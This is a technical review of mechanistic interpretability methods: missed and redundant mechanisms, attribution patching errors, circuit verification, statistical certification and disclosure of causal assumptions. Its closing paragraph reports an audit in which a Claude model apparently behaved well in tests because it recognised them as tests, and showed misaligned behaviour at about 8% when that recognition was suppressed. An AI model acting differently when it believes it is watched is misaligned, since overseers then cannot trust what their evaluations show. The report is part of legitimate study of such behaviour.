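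There are too many sets of heads to score, so the researchers built JuntaLearner to learn which are worth testing. It gives each head an adjustable score, draws sets that favour high-scoring heads, measures the effect of removing each set, and raises the scores of heads in sets whose removal does more damage. The sets start large, to catch effects that need several removals, and then shrink to distinguish between their members.

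JuntaLearner did only slightly better than removing heads one at a time. Both methods were scored on how much of the behaviour disappears when the selected heads are removed, with more weight given to small circuits. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with default settings and 0.67 when tuned for each task, compared with 0.64 for exact single-head tests. Training on shrinking sets helped on all three models, but pinning every eligible witness lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On the slowest task for Llama 3.1 8B, training took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head, but on the two smaller models it was slower than exact testing. JuntaLearner produces a ranking rather than a bound, so it could still miss an important group.

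Freezing attention resembles pinning witnesses because it prevents later attention patterns from compensating. The frozen-attention effect may therefore be better than the total effect for judging whether feature A produced the answer on this run. The total effect is the right quantity for predicting the result of removing A.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

A feature can also influence the answer by being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which features for known people and familiar questions suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, the explanation has to include why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

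An invented example shows why the graph misses this. A "can't answer" feature normally receives an input of +3, and a "known name" feature contributes −5. The total is −2, so the "can't answer" feature stays at zero, and so do its outgoing edges. If the "known name" feature is removed, the input becomes +3 and the "can't answer" feature lowers the answer's logit by 3. Removing the "can't answer" feature alone changes nothing, and neither does removing both. The interaction is 0 − 3 − 0 = −3. The graph contains no path for the "known name" feature's 3-logit effect.

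A researcher who suspects an inactive feature can add it to the graph, but there are tens of millions of features to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by pairing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about the invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

Comparing two prompts finds only the features that the chosen contrast switches on. A feature suppressed in both prompts stays hidden, and choosing a useful contrast requires a guess about the mechanism. A feature that differs between the prompts may also have nothing to do with the answer, so testing its effect still requires an intervention.

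Another approach, suggested by Ameisen and colleagues, is to remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features switch on. This would take about 2,000 runs for the 20-token prompt considered earlier. This test also fails when active features are redundant. If two features each contribute −5 in the example above, removing either one still leaves the input at −2, so the "can't answer" feature stays off.

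### Options for a sensitivity analysis

The calculations in this section are illustrations, not published methods. One option is to add a sensitivity parameter, r, for the share of a loss that the rest of the network repairs. If removing a feature with everything else held fixed causes a loss of D logits, the total effect is D(1 − r). If D is 1.2 and the claim requires an effect of at least 0.3, the tipping point is r = 0.75. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues at 0.5 logits, r was about 0.24 in the largest model and 1.1 in the smallest, so the claim would hold at the largest model's value but not at the smallest's.

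To limit the joint effect of missing mechanisms, we need a parameter for how much they interact. Suppose that a graph leaves out ten heads, and removing any one of them changes the logit by at most 0.05. Their single effects add up to at most 0.5. If each of the 45 pairs can add up to κ (kappa), and larger groups add nothing further, the limit becomes 0.5 + 45κ. For a claim that fails at a change of 2 logits, the limit reaches that threshold when κ ≈ 0.033. The results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues imply a much larger interaction, about 0.63, between two heads in GPT-2's name circuit. With 100 missing heads and the same total of 0.5 for single effects, the limit reaches 2 logits when κ ≈ 0.0003. The calculation needs no extra runs, but the assumption about larger groups can be wrong, and the limit soon becomes too wide to support any claim.

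Testing groups of parts replaces assumptions with measurements but requires many more runs. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples. A researcher who already suspects which parts are primary can use far fewer runs with the method of Gong and colleagues, which removes the primary set and measures how much the effect of removing each other head grows. This takes 284 evaluations for the three name movers and the 141 remaining heads. The method ranked the documented backups well above most other heads, but it did worse than chance when the researchers started from three incorrect heads whose removal caused similar damage. Its scores also agreed only weakly with measured repair on other mechanisms, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. Without a suspected primary set, a researcher can still detect some missed groups by removing random subsets.

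The easiest option is to restrict the claim to a single intervention, for example "removing A alone from this prompt, with everything else free to respond, lowers the logit by 0.3". This takes one extra run and requires no assumption about interactions.

The restriction to particular prompts also matters. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that several circuits for the name task agreed with GPT-2 on at least 97% of the prompts it answers correctly but reproduced only 11–42% of its mistakes. Restoring omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of mistakes the published circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, but barely changed its agreement on correct answers.

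A restricted claim gives little information about the mechanism. It doesn't show that A is unimportant, because a backup may have replaced it. It also isn't enough to predict the result of removing A together with another component, which a developer would need to know before trying to disable a behaviour.

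## Which limits can be proved or certified by sampling?

One rerun is enough to check a claim about a single intervention on a single prompt. Claims about every input in a range, every component of a model or the average prompt cover more cases than anyone can run, so they need a proof or a statistical guarantee. The available methods limit different quantities:

| Method | What it limits | Where the limit holds |
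|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The largest gap between a circuit's output and the model's | Every input in a continuous region |
| Tests on random subsets | The largest effect of any single component that a fast estimate ranked low | A chosen set of prompts, at a chosen confidence level |
| Confidence sequences | The average score of an explanation | Stated distributions of inputs and interventions, at a chosen confidence level |

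### Proving that a circuit matches the model

A circuit that matches the model on sampled inputs may still differ from it on inputs close by. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software to rule this out. They make a copy of the circuit, set everything outside it to zero, and join the copy to the full model so that both receive the same input. The software treats the pair as one network and tries to prove that

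|f_model(z) − f_circuit(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within a distance ε of some chosen examples. Here f is the logit of the correct class and δ is a tolerance set by the researcher. To find a circuit, they start with the full network and go through its components from the last layer to the first, dropping each one if the proof still succeeds without it.

A second certificate concerns the excluded components more directly, because it lets them take any values they would have on another input from the region instead of setting them to zero. The software must then prove that the circuit's output on the original example stays within δ. This is a worst-case bound because it assumes only that the excluded components' values come from inputs in the region.

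Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks. One classifies handwritten digits and has 10,479 parameters, with hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons. The other three have between 8 and 72 convolutional filters. Finding a circuit with the first certificate took 3 to 50 minutes on average, depending on the network, while a search that only checked sampled inputs took less than a second. But only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the faster search stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. All the certified circuits did, and they were at most about a quarter larger. Circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation met the second certificate's condition 33% to 63% of the time.

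A wider region makes small circuits harder to certify. When each pixel of the digits could vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the circuits from the faster search passed, and the certified circuits grew from about 16 neurons to 29, which is most of the network.

The method is far from working on large language models. Exact verification is NP-hard even for simple networks, so its running time can grow exponentially. Hadad and colleagues limit the search for each proof to 45 seconds. The smallest GPT-2 has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the digit network. It also has attention layers, and bounds on these quickly loosen with depth. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that this approach, and a related one that proves a minimum accuracy for a model, still work only on small models.

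In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) obtained a proof at the scale of GPT-2 small by rebuilding the model. Somani trained a variant with attention and activation functions that are easier to verify, removed layer normalisation, and replaced the circuit's attention heads with short programs that select where to read. The final circuit has three edges and selects a single or double mark to close a quotation. A solver took 67 seconds to confirm several properties of the circuit, including that it outputs the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

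One of these properties limits the effect of anything missing from the last step. Without normalisation, the right mark's lead over the wrong one is a linear function of the final residual stream. If no entry of the stream changes by more than ε, the lead falls by at most

ε · ‖u − u′‖₁

where u and u′ are the output vectors of the two marks and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Even on the least secure prompt, the decision survives any change of up to 0.015 per entry. As an illustration (the paper does not put it this way), an omitted mechanism that adds less than 0.015 to every entry can't change any of the 1,280 decisions.

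Somani does not claim that redundant mechanisms are absent. After a program was installed in a test model with about 8,000 parameters, ordinary retraining restored the right behaviour but bypassed the program. Somani also tried a nearly identical task with brackets instead of quotation marks, where the only circuit that matched exactly kept all 144 heads.

Even an exact match does not mean that the excluded parts do nothing, as a toy network from Hadad and colleagues illustrates. It has two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Its output is true when an odd number of the components are true.

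| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 6 | always false |

Components 2 to 6 cancel out, so the output is x₂, and component 1 alone matches the network on every input. Components 2 and 4 together also match it. But removing only component 2 from the full network gives the wrong answer whenever x₁ is true (an added illustration). The second kind of certificate would not reveal this problem, because the five excluded components cancel out no matter which input their values come from.

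### Sampling for missed components

On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, far too many to patch one at a time. Researchers instead use attribution patching to estimate each component's effect, then patch only the highest-ranked components. This reveals which components the estimate ranked too high, but those it wrongly left out of the top group are never tested.

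*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two common reasons why the gradient misses important components. The first is saturation. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.999, and a patch lowers that position's score by 10. The softmax is almost flat at 0.999, so the gradient predicts that the weight will fall only to about 0.99, but it actually falls to about 0.04.

The second reason is cancellation. If a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, its total effect is 0.2. An error of only 4% in the indirect part reduces the estimate to 0.008. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

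For saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly for every patched query and key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes in total. It also counts the effect that queries and keys have by moving attention, which an attribution graph does not. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Both changes reduced the number of missed components in models with up to 12 billion parameters.

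Some components could still be missed, so they also developed a statistical test. They set aside the top of the ranking (1,024 components in one example) and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with probability q. For each component n, they calculate

estimate(n) = average effect of subsets with n − average effect of subsets without n

The other components vary at random in both groups, so their effects tend to average out. A t-test gives an upper limit on the size of n's effect, and the highest of these limits applies to every component outside the top group. Each run provides evidence about all the components at once, so this method takes much less computation than testing them individually.

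Random sampling can limit how many components with large effects go undetected. Suppose a researcher patches 300 components chosen independently at random and finds no large effect. If a share r of all components had large effects, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% when r exceeds 0.99%. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of components have a large effect. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

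*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) reports that all 393 interventions on a mechanism in simple recurrent networks broke the behaviour, as predicted. If the tests were independent, the prediction's failure rate is below 0.8% by the same formula.

Even if only a small share of components have large effects, those components could still form a whole mechanism. In the earlier example of a 20-token prompt with 2,000 active features, a limit of 1% allows almost 20 features with large effects. The test by Kramár and colleagues is stronger because it puts an upper bound on the effect of every component, not just on the share with large effects.

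However, their test assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. They prove that if components interact in pairs, the estimate for component n is off by q times the sum of its interactions. With q = 0.1, the test would estimate an effect of 0.1 for each head in the earlier OR gate, although removing both heads lowers the output by 1. So a low limit from this test does not rule out a large joint effect.

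The same runs can provide some evidence about groups. With q = 0.1, any given pair has a 1% chance of being in each subset, so 300 subsets have a 95% chance of including both members at least once. For a given group of three, the chance is only 26%. Even when a subset contains the whole group, the effects of removing everything else in the subset may obscure the group's own effect.

### Better estimates since 2024

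Work in 2026 made the gradient estimates more accurate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not to the nonlinearity at the patched component. If δ is the change in the activation, the true effect on the measure M is

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where ∇M is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching uses only the first term. One more backward pass gives the second, and its size relative to the first indicates how far to trust the original estimate.

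One attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching. For this head, the second term was 1.32 times as large as the first, above the warning threshold of 0.3. Adding the second term moved the head up to 12th. In a larger test on another model, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but most of its warnings were false alarms.

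The improvement depends heavily on the task. On the name task in Llama 3.1 8B, a version that splits the patch into five steps reduced the error for the five most important heads from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. On factual questions in Gemma 2 9B, the error fell only from 60.8% to 56.9%. Zhang and Wang also derive a limit on the remainder, but it depends on how quickly the second derivatives change along the patch, which they had to estimate from three points. The resulting limit held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B, so in practice it is not a guarantee.

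Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch some components and use the results to correct attribution patching's estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so the method patches a small representative sample, takes the median error and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. It uses the remaining patching runs on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The method also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters.

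A smaller average error does not rule out a serious miss. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a shift by the median does little to correct such outliers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurate estimates of separate effects do not imply that a circuit is faithful when a researcher intervenes on its parts together.

### Certifying an average

Researchers often report a single average, such as the share of a behaviour that a circuit restores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to attach a guarantee to it. The researcher first has to state the estimand:

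θ = average of Y(X, I)

Here X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. In a patching experiment, the model runs on a corrupted prompt while the circuit's activations come from the clean prompt. The score is

Y = (g(patched) − g(corrupted)) / (g(clean) − g(corrupted))

where g is the measured output, such as the margin between two names. Negative values count as 0 and values over 1 count as 1.

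If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of

average score ± √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

With 1,000 scores, the interval is about ±0.043. The formula holds for independent scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. A researcher who tries all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the best one needs to divide the 0.05 by 144, which widens the interval to ±0.066.

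The interval is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because every check is another chance to be misled by luck. A *confidence sequence* solves this problem by giving an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true average. One way to build it is to divide the 5% error allowance among all possible values of n, in shares proportional to 1/n². After 1,000 tests, the interval is then ±0.095, more than twice as wide as the original interval.

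Asiaee also uses a narrower kind of sequence based on betting. For each candidate average m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will be higher or lower than m. After each score Y, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rejects any m for which the capital reaches 20. If every score is 0.97 and λ is 0.5, for example, the capital of a gambler betting against m = 0.90 grows by 3.5% per test and reaches 20 after 88 tests. When the scores vary little, as here, betting needs far fewer tests than Hoeffding's inequality, which always allows for the widest possible variation.

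In Asiaee's experiments, betting typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a Hoeffding sequence. For a 13-head circuit on GPT-2's name task, betting certified an average recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests, compared with 1,875 for the Hoeffding sequence. Certifying 0.95 took 357 tests with betting, while the Hoeffding sequence had not reached that threshold after 2,000. In a simulation with repeated checks and early stopping, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

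The result applies only to the stated interventions. Asiaee reduced a hidden layer of a digit classifier from 512 neurons to 256, then swapped activations between images in both the original and the reduced network. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

A high average can also hide failures. Average recovery can be 0.90 even if there is no recovery on a tenth of the prompts.

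### Can the tests reach the missing mechanism?

Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from identifying the right causal structure, and the method does only the first. For example, in GPT-2, a circuit with only the three name movers reached a certified recovery of 0.90 after 110 tests, almost as quickly as the 13-head circuit. Yet removing these heads does little damage, because backup heads take over. Restoring the name movers alone recovers most of the behaviour, but the certificate provides no information about the backups.

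Freezing attention can exclude a mechanism from testing in the same way. If attention patterns keep their original values in every test, even a million tests provide no evidence about effects that occur through changes in those patterns. A formal proof about a network with frozen attention has the same limitation.

Sampling can limit the attention-routed effect if each test includes a run with attention free to change. The following design is an illustration, not a published method. For each randomly chosen prompt and feature, the researcher removes the feature twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free, and calculates

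Y = |attention-routed effect| / (|attention-routed effect| + |frozen-attention effect|)

counting Y as 0 if both effects are zero. If the average over 1,000 tests is 0.05, Hoeffding's interval puts the true average below 0.093. The attention-routed effect can then be larger than the frozen-attention effect in at most 19% of cases, since a higher share would push the average above 0.093. This limit includes every mechanism that changes attention when a single feature is removed, whether or not anyone has identified it. It does not include mechanisms that respond only when several features are removed together, unless the researcher also samples groups of features.

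## How should an assumed strength be chosen, tested and reported?

Sampling can bound an attention-routed effect only if the researcher can run the model. Otherwise, the researcher has to assume a bound on the excluded mechanism's strength. A tipping point is then of little use without a reason to think the real strength is below it. To find such a reason, the researcher can compare the excluded mechanism with known components, test the procedure on a network whose mechanism is known, or repeat the analysis with a method that excludes less.

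### Comparing the hidden part with known components

Suppose a claim fails only if a hidden path has an effect of at least 1.5 logits, and the largest known head has an effect of 0.75. The hidden path would then need at least twice the effect of that head. Statisticians similarly compare an unmeasured confounder with measured covariates. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) defines the sensitivity parameter as a limit on the ratio of unmeasured to measured confounding. This makes the choice of benchmark explicit and lets the analysis include uncertainty in the measured confounding.

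How large a tipping point is relative to the known components depends on how the researcher measures those components. In GPT-2's name circuit, the higher of the two groups' scores was 0.74 in the ordinary test but 1.16 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues prevented other heads from compensating. A tipping point of 1.5 is about twice the ordinary score but only about 1.3 times the score without compensation.

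A component's effect also varies between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. If such effects were normally distributed, about one prompt in 44 would show at least twice the average effect, so even the known head would sometimes exceed a safety margin of two. Gradient-based estimates varied even more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. Measuring the yardstick by exact patching on the prompt under study is therefore safer.

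A more basic problem is that the hidden mechanism may not resemble the known ones, just as an unmeasured covariate in statistics may not resemble the measured ones. Resemblance is especially hard to assume for attribution graphs, because they find components through the content they copy and leave out the effects those components have by changing where the model attends.

Measured attention-routed effects are a closer comparison. If freezing attention removes a share s of a total effect, the attention-routed effect is s/(1 − s) times the frozen-attention effect. For illustration, converting the medians that Tanyel and Ayvaz report gives ratios of 0.19 to 0.35 for verb agreement and 1.3 to 2.6 for words like "any". A reasonable limit for one task can therefore be about seven times too small for another. These medians come from directions trained to change the answer, so they are only a rough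 guide for ordinary features.

### Hiding a known mechanism

A researcher can also test the whole procedure on a network whose mechanism is known, by excluding part of the mechanism, calculating the range as if that part were unknown, and checking whether the range contains the true effect. No published study appears to have done this for an attribution graph, so this design is an illustration. The researcher has to fix the rule for choosing the sensitivity parameter before looking at the true effects. The width of the ranges also matters, because a wide enough range always contains the true effect. If the range contains the true effect in all of 60 independent tests, the failure rate on similar cases is below 5% with 95% confidence.

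Such tests need networks with built-in circuits. A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so every step of the computation is known. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and their features never overlap. InterpBench therefore provides 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known circuits. 85 of the circuits come from compiled programs, and one is a simplified version of GPT-2's name circuit.

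The training enforces each circuit with two penalties. The first penalises any difference between the network's output and the program's after the researchers replace a component's activation, and the value of the matching step in the program, with those from another input. The second penalises any change in the network's output when they replace activations outside the circuit. Without the second penalty, components outside the circuit still affected the answers. Even with both, replacing outside components with zeros (zero ablation) had some effect, which Gupta and colleagues say may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true". But researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable, and mean ablation showed no such effect.

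InterpBench models have too few features for a meaningful test of learned dictionaries. The five-layer language model in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), trained on children's stories, is a better test bed for reconstruction errors. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 can be active at a time, so each layer's output is a sum of a few known vectors that a good dictionary should recover.

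In the middle layer, a transcoder of matching size had a normalised reconstruction error of 1%, but the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder feature averaged 0.709. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, at 3.8% and 0.465. So the features may differ from the model's own units even when the error nodes are small. However, the model has ordinary attention heads, so it has no known answer against which to test frozen attention.

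*Tracr-Injection* (2025) distils known algorithms into pre-trained language models, which could make hidden-mechanism tests more realistic. But researchers can only plant mechanisms they have already thought of, and planted circuits may lack the redundancy of natural ones. InterpBench's first penalty discourages self-repair, because replacing a circuit component has to change the output as the program predicts. A range could therefore contain the true value in every InterpBench model and still miss it in GPT-2, where backup heads take over. Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum standard because they think a method that fails on these small models is unlikely to work on large ones.

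The test also has to compare the range with the true effect, because a wrong circuit can score higher on faithfulness than the right one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some components of known circuits for others, keeping the circuits the same size. They scored each version by replacing all activations outside the circuit with others and measuring how closely the output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked how often each version gave the model's answer on new prompts.

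When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the version with the better score did worse on new prompts in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. For a GPT-2 circuit that compares years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with such replacements and 53.4% with zeros. Geng and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to the replacement itself, which gives the remaining components unusual inputs. When they restored selected activations from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, 96 reversals disappeared. Their check on new prompts also replaces activations outside the circuit, so it measures behaviour under intervention and doesn't directly reveal the true mechanism.

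### Repeating the analysis with a method that excludes less

The most informative check is to include the missing part and see whether the result falls within the predicted range. Suppose the effect with attention frozen is 0.4, and a researcher assumes that the attention-routed effect is at most half as large in either direction, which puts the total effect between 0.2 and 0.6. If a run with attention unfrozen gives 2.0, as in the earlier example of a hypothetical head, the assumption was wrong. The researcher should then allow for stronger effects on similar prompts that they can't rerun.

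When a rerun is impossible, a published analysis that traces attention may help, though every method excludes something. If a neuron graph and a transcoder graph both freeze attention, they could agree perfectly and still miss the same effect routed through attention. Agreement between two methods is evidence only about the parts that one includes and the other leaves out.

A method that includes more can also exaggerate what it finds. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether language models reuse the real cause of an answer when they explain that answer. The cause was a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. It raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the named option very well, and changing the activations along it affected the explanation's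 next-token probabilities more than changing them along a comparable random direction.

Most of this effect, which looked like evidence that the explanation used the cue, was not specific to the cue. When Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, changing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. An apparent hidden path needs a similar control before a researcher uses its size to set a sensitivity parameter. Eftekharizadeh warns that failing the control means only that the path is "not established", since the model might use the cue in a way the test didn't cover.

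### Stability is a different matter

Some researchers test an explanation by changing the settings or data and checking whether the result stays the same. This measures how much the result depends on those choices, but if attention is frozen throughout, every run can give an effect of 0.4 when the total effect is 2.0.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tests the thresholds for pruning an attribution graph. CIRCUS builds one graph for a prompt, prunes it with B different pairs of node and edge thresholds, and gives each edge e the stability score

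s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. The settings combine a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, or the reverse. If each setting were stricter than the last, the consensus would always equal the strictest graph.

Parekh tested 50 short factual prompts on Gemma-2 (2B) and 20 on Llama 3.2 (1B). The consensus was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least one setting. With nine settings, the consensus still held 81% of the full graph's total absolute edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. On average, two pruned graphs of the same prompt shared only about a third of the edges that appeared in either.

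Patching gave some evidence that the consensus matters causally. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with values from a prompt with a different answer. The output moved towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Patching every node that survived at least one setting moved it by 34.2. For individual edges, the stability score only weakly predicted the approximate effect of ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.29. All the settings prune the same graph, so a mechanism missing from that graph can't appear in any of the pruned versions.

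Méloux and colleagues varied more of the process when they looked for circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 (1B). Circuits from resampled data overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 79% for newly generated datasets and 80% for paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 80%.

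The method's settings could matter even more than the data. For the year-comparison task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the method averages scores over prompts and which replacement activations it uses produced two circuits with an overlap of 8.6% (3 shared edges out of 35). Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs.

Low overlap is not evidence of a missing mechanism either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different edges, but those edges also worked for the other word groups. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

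To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, their method found differences in both structure and function. The result for word frequency is therefore unlikely to be a simple failure of the tests, though they could have missed very small differences.

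Stability is still worth measuring first, because a tipping point for an edge is hard to interpret if the edge disappears at a slightly different threshold. But a stability analysis is informative about an omission only if some runs include the missing part.

### What researchers disclose

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state such omissions. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to determine a causal effect. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit.

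Two people coded 30 papers, and neither found a section dedicated to identification assumptions in any of them. Under a strict rule, 19 papers gave a validation score instead of stating their assumptions; under a permissive rule, 26 did. For example, a paper might report a large patching effect as evidence for a circuit without considering parallel routes. The 19 papers included all six on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching.

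These counts can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately. The coders also read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. They were unlikely to find a dedicated section that way, so the result of zero out of 30 is weak evidence that such sections are missing. An earlier audit of ten papers provides better evidence because one coder also searched the main text. None of the ten had a dedicated section, but six discussed some of their assumptions.

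Agreement between the coders was also low. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.43 for whether a score replaced the assumptions and 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts depend on the coding rules, and base their argument on the principle that a causal claim needs stated assumptions.

They propose that authors do five things:

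1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the causal effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

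A tipping point can meet the last two requirements, because it gives the size of failure that would overturn the claim. Mechanistic Validity (2026), an online framework with a similar aim, also requires every verdict to state its scope and level of description, such as which components perform a computation or what algorithm they implement.

### A model statement

In this invented example, a team wants to analyse a published result about a model it can't run. The developer froze attention, removed feature A and recomputed everything else, and the logit of answer B fell by 2.0.

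| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this prompt, removing A lowers the logit of B by at least 0.4 when attention can respond. |
| Excluded part | Changes in attention patterns. |
| Sensitivity parameter | r, the attention-routed effect divided by the frozen-attention effect. The total effect is 2.0 × (1 + r). |
| Range | If r is between −0.5 and 0.5, the total effect is between 1.0 and 3.0. |
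| Tipping point | r = −0.8, where the total effect is exactly 0.4. |
| Reason for plausibility | In an open model, the strongest opposing head had r = −0.4 by itself. On 60 new prompts of the same kind, r was between −0.5 and 0.5 in 57 cases and below −0.8 in one. |

The comparison with a single head makes the claim look safer than it is. The hidden effect would need to be twice as strong as the strongest opposing head's, but two heads of that strength acting together would be enough. The 60 prompts are more useful because they include the combined effect of all the heads. One of them was beyond the tipping point, so with 95% confidence the rate on prompts drawn in the same way is below about 8%.

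That figure applies to the open model. Extending it to the developer's model requires assuming that attention responds similarly in both, and the statement should include that assumption. The developer could find out whether it does by running the prompt again with attention free to change.

### Would such statements become boilerplate?

One objection is that authors would soon fill in these sections without thinking. The history of the E-value gives this some support. In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum warned that automated E-values could become an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. Their later review, *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found that only 14 of 87 papers reporting E-values concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main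 findings.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that E-values are misused. Of the same 87 papers, only 34 named a specific confounder they had not accounted for, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. They also suspect that researchers report E-values mainly when they are large. But they point out that 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. They recommend that journals require some form of sensitivity analysis, and that researchers name likely confounders and compare the E-value with known associations.

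Lin and Liu give a similar reply for interpretability, asking reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory checklists. The objection is strong against a rule that requires only a number or a standard list of caveats. It is weaker against the last row of the model statement, because an author can't complete that row without measuring something or admitting that no measurement exists.

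### Is formal disclosure premature?

Another objection is that interpretability is too young for formal rules. Lin and Liu reply that under their proposal authors only have to state what their interventions already assume, without adopting a particular causal framework or the estimators of econometrics. For example, authors don't need a mature theory to report that they froze attention, because that is a fact about the experiment.

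The reply is less convincing for numerical ranges, because few studies have measured attention-routed effects and the measured shares differ greatly between tasks. A precise range based on a poorly supported limit could mislead readers more than saying that the effect is unknown. In such cases, an author can leave out the range and still report the tipping point, which doesn't depend on the limit.

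### Is usefulness a better test?

A more fundamental objection is that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps with a task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen to track a more important goal.

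The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It spent much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error, but it was unclear what a lower, non-zero error meant. It learned more from testing on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was largely false.

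The post's main example of success is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They discovered that the original result was misleading without needing a complete account of the mechanism.

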